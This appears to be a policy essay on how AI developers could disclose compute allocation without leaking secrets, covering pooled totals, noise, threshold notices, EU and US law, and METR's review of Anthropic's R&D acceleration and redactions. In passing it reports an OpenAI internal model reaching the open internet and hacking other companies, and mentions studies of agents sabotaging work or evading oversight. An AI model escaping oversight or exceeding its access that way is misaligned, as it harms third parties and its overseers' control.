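In the five-company example, the three smallest companies use 30 units together. If the second-largest company can estimate this figure to within 10%, it can work out that the largest uses between 37 and 43 units. The true figure is 40, so the error is at most 7.5%, and the total fails a 10% rule that it seemed to pass comfortably. The total fails whenever the second-largest company can estimate the three smallest companies' combined use to within about 13%.

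Epoch AI's estimates of total fleets are less accurate than that, but a company that rents chips to a rival may be able to make more accurate ones. Each time a developer publishes its own figure, fewer unknown amounts remain in the total, so everyone can more easily estimate by subtraction how much compute the companies that haven't disclosed theirs use.

### What successive totals reveal

A total that passes every test can still leak information when readers compare it with the next one. Suppose the five companies' figures are for pre-training, and readers learn from the news that the largest company has paused all its pre-training. The total drops from 100 units in one quarter to 60 in the next. If the other four companies' use hasn't changed, the largest had been using 40 units.

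Both totals pass the 10% rule. In the second quarter, the two largest figures are 30 and 15, which leaves 15 units from the remaining companies, far more than 10% of 30. But comparing the two totals is unsafe. The second-largest company can make the most accurate estimate of the paused company's use, because it knows exactly how its own use changed and only has to guess the change for the three smallest. If their combined use grew or shrank by up to 10%, its estimate would still be between 37 and 43 units.

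News of this kind sometimes becomes public, as when Anthropic's prospectus mentioned its delayed training run. Rivals with access to a quarterly total of compute use could have looked for the gap in it.

A change in the pool's membership causes a similar problem. If a sixth developer joins with 12 units, the total rises from 100 to 112. Publishing that quarter's total both with and without the new member would keep the series continuous, but the difference between the two totals would be the new member's exact figure. Starting a new series is safer, though it leaves a break in the data.

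The p% rule would not quite work for the change between two totals, because it only makes sense when every contribution is zero or more, and some companies' compute falls from one quarter to the next. An organisation running the pool would have to check each new total against what rivals could plausibly know, including any pauses reported in the news. It could withhold the figure for a quarter with a known pause, although readers would notice the gap. Annual totals would help more, since a pause of a few weeks is a small part of a year and the other companies' compute would have changed too much for a rival to isolate the pause by subtracting one total from the next.

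### Competition law

Pooling data can also create legal problems, because the companies are competitors. In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts can find that an exchange of information violates the Act even if the companies never agreed on a price. For example, if two developers learned that the whole industry was short of chips for serving customers, each might feel safe raising prices.

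The antitrust risk remains even if companies share the data through a third party. In *Todd v. Exxon* (2001), a federal appeals court revived a lawsuit about salary data that oil companies had exchanged through a consultant. The court considered, among other things, how recent and specific the data were and whether the companies had made them public. Publishing a pooled total is therefore easier to defend than circulating it privately among the developers.

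From 1996 to 2023, companies that wanted to exchange data had fairly clear rules. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce American competition law, set out a "safety zone" in their Statements of Antitrust Enforcement Policy in Health Care. The agencies would not challenge a survey of prices or pay that met the zone's conditions, except in extraordinary circumstances. The table compares those conditions with a hypothetical quarterly total of the five largest developers' compute, using Epoch AI's fleet estimates.

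| Condition of the safety zone | Total for the five developers |
|---|---|
| A third party manages the survey | Easy to meet |
| The companies' data are more than three months old | Met only if the third party waits |
| At least five companies contribute to each statistic | Only just met |
| No company accounts for more than 25% of a statistic | Not met: OpenAI has 28% and Google DeepMind 26% |
| Readers cannot identify any one company's figures | Doubtful, given what the companies know about each other |

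The zone was written for hospitals and doctors, but companies in many other industries relied on it too, according to Faegre Drinker's *FTC Joins DOJ and Withdraws Policy Statements Governing Information Exchanges* (2023). The Justice Department withdrew the statements in February 2023, and the FTC followed on 14 July. The Justice Department thought they had become "overly permissible on certain subjects, such as information sharing", as quoted in Morris, Manning & Martin's *FTC Withdraws Healthcare Antitrust Policy Statements*. Since then, both agencies have judged exchanges case by case. A pool that met all the old conditions might still be lawful, but its members could no longer count on the agencies not to challenge it.

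Separate guidelines from 2000 covered collaboration between competitors more generally. Mondaq's *DOJ And FTC Seek Public Input For Guidance On Business Collaborations* explains that these also had a safety zone for collaborations whose members together had no more than 20% of any affected market. The leading AI developers would almost certainly have exceeded that limit. The agencies withdrew these guidelines too, in December 2024.

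They are now considering a replacement. In February 2026 they opened an inquiry, and the FTC lists information and data sharing among the subjects that might need new guidance. They later extended the comment deadline from April to 21 May. The law firm Pillsbury notes that early commenters disagreed about what the guidance should do. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), which favours free markets, asked for explicit safe harbours for companies that work together on AI safety and cybersecurity. The agencies were still revising the guidelines in July, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) asked a panel of competition experts what the new ones should cover.

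Sharing data for safety is easier to defend than agreeing to slow down, but developers may want to do both. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors whether competing AI companies need special protection to coordinate or slow the release of new capabilities for safety reasons, or whether existing law can already distinguish genuine safety work from collusion. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for more safety regulation while also seeking antitrust exemptions so that they can agree on limits to development. Pooled compute figures would help companies keep such an agreement, so the FTC might well view the figures with the same suspicion.

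In the European Union, the main guidance is the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which cover exchanges through a third party as well as direct ones. Under the guidelines, the outcome depends on the market and the kind of information. There is no safety zone based on a fixed number of participants, and no fixed age at which data stop being sensitive. Totals that make individual companies hard to recognise are less likely to cause problems, but any exchange is riskier in a market with few companies. The guidelines list current and future production capacity among the kinds of information that competitors may break the law by exchanging, whatever the effect. An AI developer's compute for serving customers is arguably production capacity.

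The Commission has also warned that even totals can support collusion in a very concentrated market, because every member can see from a change in the total that somebody has broken the agreement. If developers had agreed to slow down, they would want the total so that they could detect such a breach.

A law that required each developer to report to a public authority would avoid much of this difficulty, since the companies would be obeying the law rather than making an agreement with each other. The authority could also receive recent, detailed figures, because it doesn't compete with anyone. Only the version shared with the companies or the public would need to be old and well aggregated.

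### Secure multi-party computation

Secure multi-party computation would let the companies calculate a total without giving their figures to anyone, including the organisation that runs the pool. In one simple method, each company splits its figure into random parts.

Suppose companies A, B and C use 40, 30 and 15 units.

1. Each company splits its figure into three random numbers that add up to it. These can be negative.
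2. It keeps one number and sends one to each of the other companies.
3. Each company adds up the three numbers it now holds and publishes the result.
4. Anyone can add the three results to get the total.

| | Held by A | Held by B | Held by C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's figure | 17 | −52 | 75 | 40 |
| B's figure | −8 | 61 | −23 | 30 |
| C's figure | 44 | −12 | −17 | 15 |
| Published result | 53 | −3 | 35 | 85 |

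Company B receives only −52 from A, which could be part of any figure. With numbers this small, a part might still give a slight hint about the size of the whole. Real systems therefore choose the parts from a very large range of numbers that wraps around at the end, like the hours on a clock, so every part is equally likely whatever the original figure.

The Boston Women's Workforce Council used a similar method, developed at Boston University, to measure the pay gap between men and women in the city. Each employer's web browser added random numbers to its payroll figures. The university received the disguised figures and the council received the random numbers in encrypted form. Subtracting the sum of the random numbers from the sum of the disguised figures gave the true totals, and neither organisation could read any single employer's payroll. Sixty-nine employers took part in 2016.

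With 69 employers, the total reveals little about any one of them. With a handful of AI developers, the method would protect each company's figure while the total is computed, but the total could still reveal it. If three companies used 50, 46 and 4 units, the total would be 100, and the second could subtract its own 46, as before, to estimate the first's figure. The companies could build the p% test into the computation and release the total only if it passed. That would take more complex methods than addition, and withholding the total would reveal that two companies dominate the pool.

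The method also doesn't stop a company from entering a false figure. If A wanted to hide its agents' work, it could split 20 instead of 40 into random parts, and the total would be 65. Someone would still have to check each company's figure before the computation and confirm that the company entered that figure.

### Adding noise

Statisticians can also protect contributors by adding noise, which means making small random changes to the figures. Since the 2007 data, the U.S. Census Bureau has done this in *County Business Patterns*, which gives employment and payroll by industry and county. The Bureau multiplies each workplace's figures by a secret random factor before adding them up. The errors mostly cancel out when a total covers many workplaces of similar size, but they stay large when one large employer dominates the total and its figures would otherwise be easiest to work out.

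With few contributors, errors in their figures have little chance to cancel out in the total. If each figure is typically off by 10%, the total for 1,000 equal contributors is typically off by about 0.3%. The total for five companies that report 40, 30, 15, 10 and 5 units is typically off by about 5.3%.

An overseer mostly cares about changes in the total, which are even harder to measure than the total itself. If the organisers choose new random factors every quarter, the errors in two successive totals combine, and the change between them is typically off by about 7.5 units. A real rise from 100 to 110 would be hard to tell from noise. Keeping the same factors would make the trend much clearer, but it would also let rivals estimate the paused company's compute use again. When its 40 units dropped out, the total might fall by 36 or 44, which is accurate enough for most rivals' purposes.

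New factors also protect less over time. If the companies' compute stayed about the same for a year, the average of four quarterly totals would typically be off by only 2.7%. AI developers' compute is currently growing too fast for averaging the totals to work well, but a rival could average the shares instead.

Differential privacy is a stricter standard, under which a published total must look nearly the same whether or not any one contributor took part. In its most common form, the noise is in proportion to the largest contribution that anyone could make:

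Scale of the noise = largest possible contribution ÷ ε

The organisers choose ε (epsilon), and a smaller value gives stronger protection. The typical error is about 1.4 times the scale. If no company can contribute more than 50 units and ε is 1, the total is typically off by about 71 units. That is less than 0.4% of a 20,000-unit total from 1,000 companies. If five companies had a total of 100 units, the published figure would be almost useless and could even be negative.

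The organisers could accept weaker privacy and add only enough noise to keep the largest company's figure uncertain by about 10%, or 4 units in the example. An overseer could then fairly reliably detect a rise of 15 units in the total, but not a rise of 2.5 units, which is all the smallest company would add by increasing the share of its compute used for research agents from 10% to 60%.

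## Ranges, thresholds and levels of access

A developer that publishes its own figures without pooling them can still avoid giving exact values. People use the word "tiers" for three ways of doing this. A band is a range, such as "20% to 40%", published in place of an exact value. In a threshold notice, the developer says only that a value has passed a set level. An access tier is a level of detail open to a defined group, such as the public, an auditor or a government office.

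### Bands

Suppose that each quarter a developer reports the share of its compute that research agents use, but only as a band. The true share grows by 25% a quarter.

| Quarter | True share | Published band |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4% | Under 5% |
| 2 | 5.5% | 5–10% |
| 3 | 6.9% | 5–10% |
| 4 | 8.6% | 5–10% |
| 5 | 10.7% | 10–20% |
| 6 | 13.4% | 10–20% |
| 7 | 16.8% | 10–20% |
| 8 | 21.0% | 20–40% |

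Bands exaggerate small changes near a boundary and hide large ones elsewhere. A rise from 19.9% to 20.1% would move the developer up a band, but a rise from 20% to 39% would not. A share that hovered around 20% would switch bands repeatedly, and readers could infer the share almost exactly from each switch. The developer could wait until the share had been past the boundary for two reports before reporting the new band, but the overseer would then learn of a real rise a quarter late.

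Readers can also narrow the range by comparing reports. In the example, the share passed 5% between the first and second quarters and 20% between the seventh and eighth, so it took between five and seven quarters to quadruple. If growth was steady, the share grew by between 22% and 32% a quarter. By the last report it had been above 20% for less than a quarter, so it was at most about 26%, although the published band extends to 40%.

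This suits an overseer, who mainly wants to know how fast the agents' share is growing. But bands do little to hide a training run. If pre-training jumped from almost nothing to 35% of the fleet, a fortnightly report in bands would show the start of the run as clearly as exact figures. On the same assumptions as before, a rival that estimated the fleet at 500,000 H100-equivalents would put a 90-day run between 3.1 × 10^26 and 6.2 × 10^26 FLOP. The true figure in that example was 5.4 × 10^26 FLOP.

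Other statements can also narrow a band. Suppose the published band stays at 20–40% for two quarters, and an auditor remarks, without giving figures for either quarter, that the share has risen by half. The earlier share must have been below 27%, or the later one would have passed 40%. The later share must be at least 30%, because the earlier one was at least 20%.

### Threshold notices

A threshold notice reveals less than a band, but it may also be much less useful. The same hypothetical run, on 175,000 H100-equivalents, would pass 10^25 FLOP after about 40 hours and finish at 54 times that level. From a notice at 10^25, an overseer would learn that a large run was under way, but not how large it would become.

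More thresholds would help the overseer, but they could also help a rival. If the developer had to announce the days on which the run passed 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, the notices would be about 15 days apart. Performing the 9 × 10^25 FLOP in between at 40% utilisation takes about 174,000 H100-equivalents, so the rival would know the size of the cluster almost exactly without having to estimate the whole fleet. Reporting once a quarter which thresholds a developer had passed would avoid this.

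A developer can also stop just short of a threshold. A model trained with 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP is probably no safer than one trained with 1.01 × 10^25, but only the second would trigger a notice. Models on the same side of a threshold can differ much more. Epoch AI compares GPT-4o with o1, which it thinks OpenAI made by giving GPT-4o extra training in reasoning. That training probably took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. The extra training and more computation when answering together raised the score on a test of difficult science questions from 48% to 77%. Epoch AI therefore suggests using compute to decide which models deserve scrutiny, and other tests to decide how capable they are.

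### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act requires providers to give notice when a model meets a compute threshold, and it sets different levels of access to information. Under Article 51, a general-purpose AI model (one that can do many different tasks) is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total. Under Article 52, the provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model meets this condition, or after the provider learns that it will. Providers plan large runs well in advance, so a notice may come before the run passes the threshold, and the date of the notice doesn't show when training started.

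The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. The list serves as an imprecise threshold notice to the public, because a provider can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its training compute, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold for other reasons.

The threshold is also inexact in practice, because the Commission's 2025 guidelines accept an estimate that the provider believes to be accurate within 30%. A provider that estimated 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith might have used 1.04 × 10^25, slightly over the threshold.

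The Act's Annex XI requires providers' technical documentation to state the computational resources used for training, for example as a number of FLOP, along with the training time and the known or estimated energy consumption. Providers must give this information on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and to national authorities, but they do not have to publish it.

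The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary guide to complying with the Act. Its Model Documentation Form specifies how much detail each recipient gets, including downstream providers, which are companies that build the model into their own products.

| Entry | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation used for training | FLOP, to at least two significant figures | Order of magnitude only | Not included |
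| Training time | Calendar days and chip-days, to at least one significant figure | Under 1 month, 1–3 months, 3–6 months or over 6 months | Not included |

For the hypothetical run, the developer would report 5.4 × 10^26 FLOP, 90 days and about 16 million chip-days to the AI Office. Dividing chip-days by days gives 178,000 chips, close to the true 175,000. The AI Office could also calculate utilisation, about 39%, and compare it with other runs to check whether the report was plausible. However, the form allows coarser rounding of chip-days. Rounded to one significant figure, they would be 20 million, and the estimate would rise to 222,000 chips.

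A national authority would learn far less. "Order of magnitude" might mean 10^26 for this run if the developer dropped the leading digit, or 10^27 if it rounded to the nearest power of ten. Even if every developer used the same convention, the range would cover a factor of ten. An analyst with the weekly shares and a rough estimate of the fleet could work out the run's compute more precisely.

There is good reason to give national authorities less precise figures. The EU has 27 member states, and each additional office that holds an exact figure could leak it. National authorities mostly supervise products built on these models, for which they seldom need the exact size of a training run. But even if a run's computation is rounded, anyone who knew its exact energy consumption and the type of chip could estimate the computation fairly well, so the energy figure needs the same protection.

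Article 78 requires everyone involved in applying the Act to respect the confidentiality of trade secrets and other business information. Authorities may request only what they strictly need, must protect it with adequate cybersecurity and must delete it when they no longer need it. The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the power to fine their providers began on 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

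The EU's arrangement covers the training of individual models. The form does not record how a company divides its compute or how much its research agents use, so even the AI Office could not detect AI R&D automation from these documents alone. But the same structure would suit disclosure of compute allocation, where one well-protected office would receive exact shares and everyone else would receive coarser ones.

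### METR's review of Anthropic

An outside reviewer can also study exact figures and publish only its conclusions. METR, a nonprofit that tests leading AI models, conducted such a review at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. It set out to assess whether the company's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration came from AI, and whether anything was likely to slow it down. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November.

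The review took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and included about 15 interviews with Anthropic's employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models, which it used mostly for data analysis.

thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's summary of the data it received. METR saw training compute in many areas of research, spending on AI agents over time, and improvements in how efficiently Anthropic used its chips. It also received benchmark scores for unreleased models, staff numbers, internal surveys and historical data on algorithmic progress. Anthropic withheld a small number of items that it considered too sensitive, and the interviews excluded some topics. METR neither asked for nor received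 access to the unreleased models themselves, according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*.

METR concluded that, by October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Most but not all of the team agreed with this estimate.

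Part of the evidence came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. After October 2025, the company's scores rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in that year as in the previous two.

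The confidence interval covers errors in each model's score, but not uncertainty from the choice of models or the assumptions behind the index. Brinsa reports that different assumptions about how task difficulty varies could put the figure anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Bot Mutiny notes that METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. Possible explanations are that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that it tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

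Anthropic had reported an acceleration of 1.7 times in its technical document on Haiku 5.5, a recent model. METR's figure was higher, which Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) attributes to newer models that the public could not yet use. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of these, Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training runs ended in July, August to September, and September to October respectively.

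Anthropic allowed METR to publish the approximate end dates of three training runs, the last within about two months of that run ending, even though rivals can use such dates to predict a launch. It gave METR different codenames from the ones it uses internally, which makes the dates harder to connect with leaks about a particular model. Its decision to allow publication weakens the case for keeping every detail of a run's timing from the public.

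METR was confident that growth in training compute, even if fast, had not sped up enough to explain the acceleration in progress. Anyone hoping to detect such an acceleration from compute figures could miss it, because progress can speed up without a matching speed-up in the growth of training compute.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. It was much less sure of AI's part in late 2025, when other factors probably mattered a lot. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that AI now let them try many more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

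In informal polls on the company's Slack, employees estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, double their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated these polls as very weak evidence. The employees answered quickly, and someone who finishes their own work faster may still have to wait for a training run. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself, although researchers described "signs of life".

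METR also did not find convincing evidence that a shortage of data, compute or new algorithms would hold Anthropic back over the next 12 months. But its view of these limits changed several times during the review, and it was not confident that it had found them all.

METR described several ways it could be wrong. The index mostly covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it could exaggerate progress on open-ended work. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent rate look more impressive. But METR could be underestimating the acceleration if automating more research tasks is already speeding up progress further.

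### What METR could not publish

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages to Anthropic, which had the right to remove any non-public information from the public version. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR kept the right to say that information had been removed and whether its findings depended on it.

The public version includes a table of important evidence that METR saw, showing what METR could and could not discuss. Bot Mutiny lists key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the things it could not describe publicly. The published report also has no separate figures for acceleration at each stage of training. Anthropic redacted even the detailed description of the data METR had received, leaving only a summary. METR says some of the redactions were difficult to describe clearly without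 revealing what they concealed.

Readers can compare METR's benchmark estimate with the scores of released models, although thezvi points out that those scores alone could fit a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. They have to trust METR on the finding about training compute. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement more than it considers ideal.

Bot Mutiny reports that METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its compute between capabilities and safety. Anthropic dropped this part of the review midway, before METR reached a conclusion. The review therefore did not confirm the 6% safety share that Anthropic published in September. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams, and they may still check the figure.

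Redactions do not always matter this much. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. That review examined the risk that AI agents inside the companies might act against their developers' wishes, but a review of what makes research faster is bound to involve more trade secrets.

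### A value just below two

METR also read the public and private versions of a risk report Anthropic wrote in August. In the public version, Anthropic said the acceleration from AI was "not yet" a factor of two. In the private version, according to Brinsa, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered a true value above two plausible.

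Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97 times. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Both descriptions are accurate, but "less than two" could also mean 1.2, a difference that matters to an overseer. METR concluded that the public report had understated the acceleration overall, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

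Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for the risks of automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further after reading the November assessment, writing in a comment quoted by thezvi that Anthropic appeared to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

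A threshold notice would be little use in a case like this if the company alone decided when to issue it, because reasonable people could disagree, on the same evidence, about whether the value was 1.9 or 2.1. One solution is to require a notice whenever the threshold lies inside the range of plausible values. With METR's range of 1.3 to 3, a company with a threshold of two would have to report that it might have crossed the threshold. The disadvantage is that a company with poor measurements would have to issue a notice much earlier than one with good measurements, though this would also give it a reason to measure better.

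### McCandlish's defence of the redactions

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, defended the redactions on the day METR published its report, in a statement that ETV Bharat reproduces. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions make its work harder for others to check. But he argued that it would be wrong to reveal exactly what was driving the acceleration, because the information was commercially sensitive and because revealing it "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the dangers that concern METR. He called this a trade-off and thought Anthropic had made the right choice, but said the company was still weighing the pros and cons.

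His argument is fairly convincing for some of the missing material. Estimates of algorithmic progress at each stage of training could show other developers which kinds of research had worked. They might also help Chinese developers, who already gain from following the leaders closely, narrow the gap further.

The risk of helping competitors is a less convincing reason to hide the evidence from everyone. A government office or a second group of evaluators could examine the evidence without helping competitors, provided that it kept the material secure. thezvi accepts the redactions as a condition of getting the review at all, but wants Congress to obtain the full report, by subpoena if necessary.

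The two reasons also make it hard to judge whether Anthropic removed too much. A table of algorithmic improvements might help rivals build dangerous systems and would certainly help them compete, so the company would have a motive to remove it even if the danger was small. Someone without a commercial interest would have to compare the original with the public version to tell which redactions were necessary for safety.

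McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace within weeks, along with new safety and security measures. The analysis could add useful evidence, but Anthropic would again choose what to include, so the analysis could not replace an independent check of what METR had to leave out.

### Rules for redactions

In METR's review, Anthropic alone decided what to redact. METR could object publicly, but it relies on companies for access, and it acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect whether it gets access in future. A better arrangement would let the developer propose redactions, with reasons for each, and let someone employed by neither side settle disputes. This person would need enough technical knowledge to see how a competitor could use a figure, and few suitable people may have never worked for a leading developer.

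The rules must also cover evidence that a developer withholds before anyone writes a report. In *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examined an Anthropic report from February 2026, METR noted that the company had not asked it to comment on any specific redactions. Yet Anthropic's report relied heavily on non-public evidence. Omitting a figure has the same effect as redacting it, but leaves no mark to alert readers. A developer should therefore list the data it refuses to provide and any planned checks it cancels, as well as the passages it removes.

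At least one outside body should see the original. For its October 2025 review of an Anthropic report on the risk that the company's models might sabotage people's work, METR received the unredacted report and a draft of Anthropic's internal review. METR later read the unredacted version of a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 and discussed the redactions in its own review (METR 2026). Those reviews let outsiders learn whether a trusted reader thought the public version was fair. In the November review, METR wrote the original itself, so nobody independent of both METR and Anthropic served as that reader.

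A public authority could take that role if it had confidentiality duties like those in the EU's AI Act. It would need the full report as well as the underlying data, because METR's staff spent weeks working out how to interpret the data and still disagreed. It would also need to compare several companies, which a reviewer inside one company cannot easily do.

Conclusions need more protection from redaction than evidence does. Anthropic let METR share METR's highest-level conclusions freely, but Scripps News reports that the redactions limited how precisely METR could describe the acceleration. A more detailed estimate is both a conclusion and evidence, so a developer could remove an unwelcome finding by calling it sensitive data. The developer and reviewer could prevent this by agreeing before the review which findings the developer may not redact. For compute allocation, these might include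 whether internal inference had grown faster than external inference, roughly by how much, and whether the reviewer could account for the whole fleet. None of these would reveal the size or date of a training run.

Finally, the rules need to set when the material the developer removed will be released. Training dates lose their value to rivals much sooner than efficient methods do, so a single delay would be too long for some material and too short for the rest. The developer could instead give each redaction its own release date, and extending that date would require a new decision.

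Someone must also keep the unredacted review until the agreed release date. Providers keep their model documentation for ten years under the Code of Practice, while authorities must delete their copies once they no longer need them. If the developer held the only unredacted copy, it could lose or change that copy. It could instead give an encrypted copy to one outside custodian and the key to another, so that neither could read the review alone but together they could release it on the agreed date.

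Faster progress makes it harder to choose a release date. If METR's central estimate is right, Anthropic now makes as much progress in one year as it used to make in two. Its technical secrets may become outdated sooner, which is a reason to release them earlier. A year's delay would also leave the public behind by what used to be two years of progress, so an authority that might need to act should receive the evidence immediately.

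## United States reporting duties and proposals

American law requires AI developers to disclose almost nothing about how they divide their compute. In 2024 the federal government came close to collecting regular reports on the largest training runs. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws on the most powerful models, but those laws focus on how companies manage risks rather than how they use compute.

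### The federal rule that never took effect

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, from October 2023, relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry for national defence. The order directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies that were training, or planned to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. These companies would have to report their safety test results and how they protected the model from theft. Companies with very large computing clusters would have to report each cluster's location and computing power.

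In September 2024 the department proposed a permanent version. According to Insurance Journal (2024), it would have covered development activities, computing clusters, cybersecurity and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to elicit dangerous behaviour from a model. Each quarter, a company would have had to notify the department of any large training run or cluster that it had or planned to have within six months, and then answer more detailed questions. A cluster would have counted if it had a fast enough network and could perform more than 10^20 operations per second, the combined 16-bit peak of about 101,000 H100s.

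The hypothetical 90-day run on 175,000 H100-equivalents would have passed both thresholds, and the government could have known about it months before it started. But the company's research agents could have quadrupled their compute use without changing anything in the notice. The rule was almost the opposite of a normalised disclosure, because it covered absolute amounts for the largest projects but not how the company divided its whole fleet.

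President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and the department never adopted the rule. The administration's later measures are mostly voluntary. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 set up a classified process for assessing what models can do in cyberattacks, according to FAS's *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*. In October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that the administration had not published the framework it uses for AI models.

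Six companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes the accord as a one-page agreement to monitor models for dangers such as hacking, have an internal team check the controls, and bring in an independent auditor. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* reports that the companies promised to hire the auditors by the end of 2026 and to convene an oversight committee by 31 January 2027. The auditors are meant to check safety controls, so they may never look at compute allocation.

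### The state laws

California's SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025. It requires large AI developers to publish a "frontier AI framework", according to the law firm Alston & Bird. The law covers companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, but its main duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

The framework must explain how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It must also cover risks from the company's own use of its models, including the risk that a model evades human oversight. The company must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of the risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

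SB 53 does not require a company to report how much compute its internal models use, or to give a breakdown of any kind. If research agents went from 5% to 20% of a company's fleet, the company would have to mention it only if its own assessment treated the change as relevant to catastrophic risk. The law requires a public report with each new model, but the report does not have to state the training compute, which the EU's AI Office can request.

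Companies may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the unredacted version for five years. These rules would work fairly well for a compute report, although they don't require anyone independent to compare the two versions.

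New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but gives companies only 72 hours to report a safety incident. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, points out that neither law requires any disclosure specific to automated research. It adds that neither would have forced OpenAI to disclose that one of its internal models had reached the open internet and hacked other companies.

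Illinois' SB 315 adds annual independent audits. The audit requirement doesn't itself require companies to report how they allocate compute, and an auditor checking a company against its own framework would have little reason to ask about allocation unless the framework covered it. If the framework did include a compute report, the company would already have an auditor who could check it.

### Penalties for a false figure

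Anthropic published its 6% safety share in a post on its website. The FTC can act against deceptive statements, but it generally has to show that the statements are likely to affect consumers' decisions, and few people choose a chatbot because of how its developer divides its chips. Investors could sue over a deliberately false post that misled them about the value of their shares. The risk of such a lawsuit is greater for a publicly traded company.

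A false statement in a safety framework is easier to punish. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how a company manages it, or whether the company follows its framework, but exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic earned about every 11 minutes in the second quarter of 2026. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Fines of this size would hardly deter a leading developer, though a public lawsuit might.

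False statements in securities filings carry much heavier penalties. If a share prospectus such as Anthropic's S-1 contains a material false statement, investors who bought the shares can sue the company even if it made an honest mistake. Directors can also be liable unless they show that they investigated with reasonable care. Anyone who deliberately lies in a filing can go to prison.

Dean and Larsen suggest that companies first include the compute report in their SB 53 framework. As soon as possible, they would move it to financial disclosures, or to a regulation with penalties strong enough to deter violations. They don't expect this to stop all misreporting. Executives might still lie, staff might hide work from them, and a company might follow the wording of the rules while moving research to another firm or into a harmless-looking category. They therefore want companies to state explicitly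 that they are not moving research in either of these ways. They also think liability would lead to much more checking inside the company, because the chief executive and the board would want to be sure the report was true.

The proposed first step would need some adjustment. SB 53 requires companies to publish and explain any material change to their frameworks within 30 days, so adding a new compute breakdown every two weeks could mean 26 revisions a year. A company could instead promise in its framework to publish regular reports separately, using a stated method. Breaking that promise would violate the law, because companies must follow their own frameworks, but the company could remove the promise in a later version.

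Securities filings are a good place to disclose total compute spending, but a weak one for the split between safety and capabilities. Securities law punishes false statements that matter to a reasonable investor, and moving research from one category to the other changes neither total compute spending nor profit. If Anthropic had spent half as much on safety compute in early 2026 as its published share implies, about $180 million, or roughly 2% of its compute costs, would belong under capabilities instead. Investors would struggle to show that they had lost money as a result.

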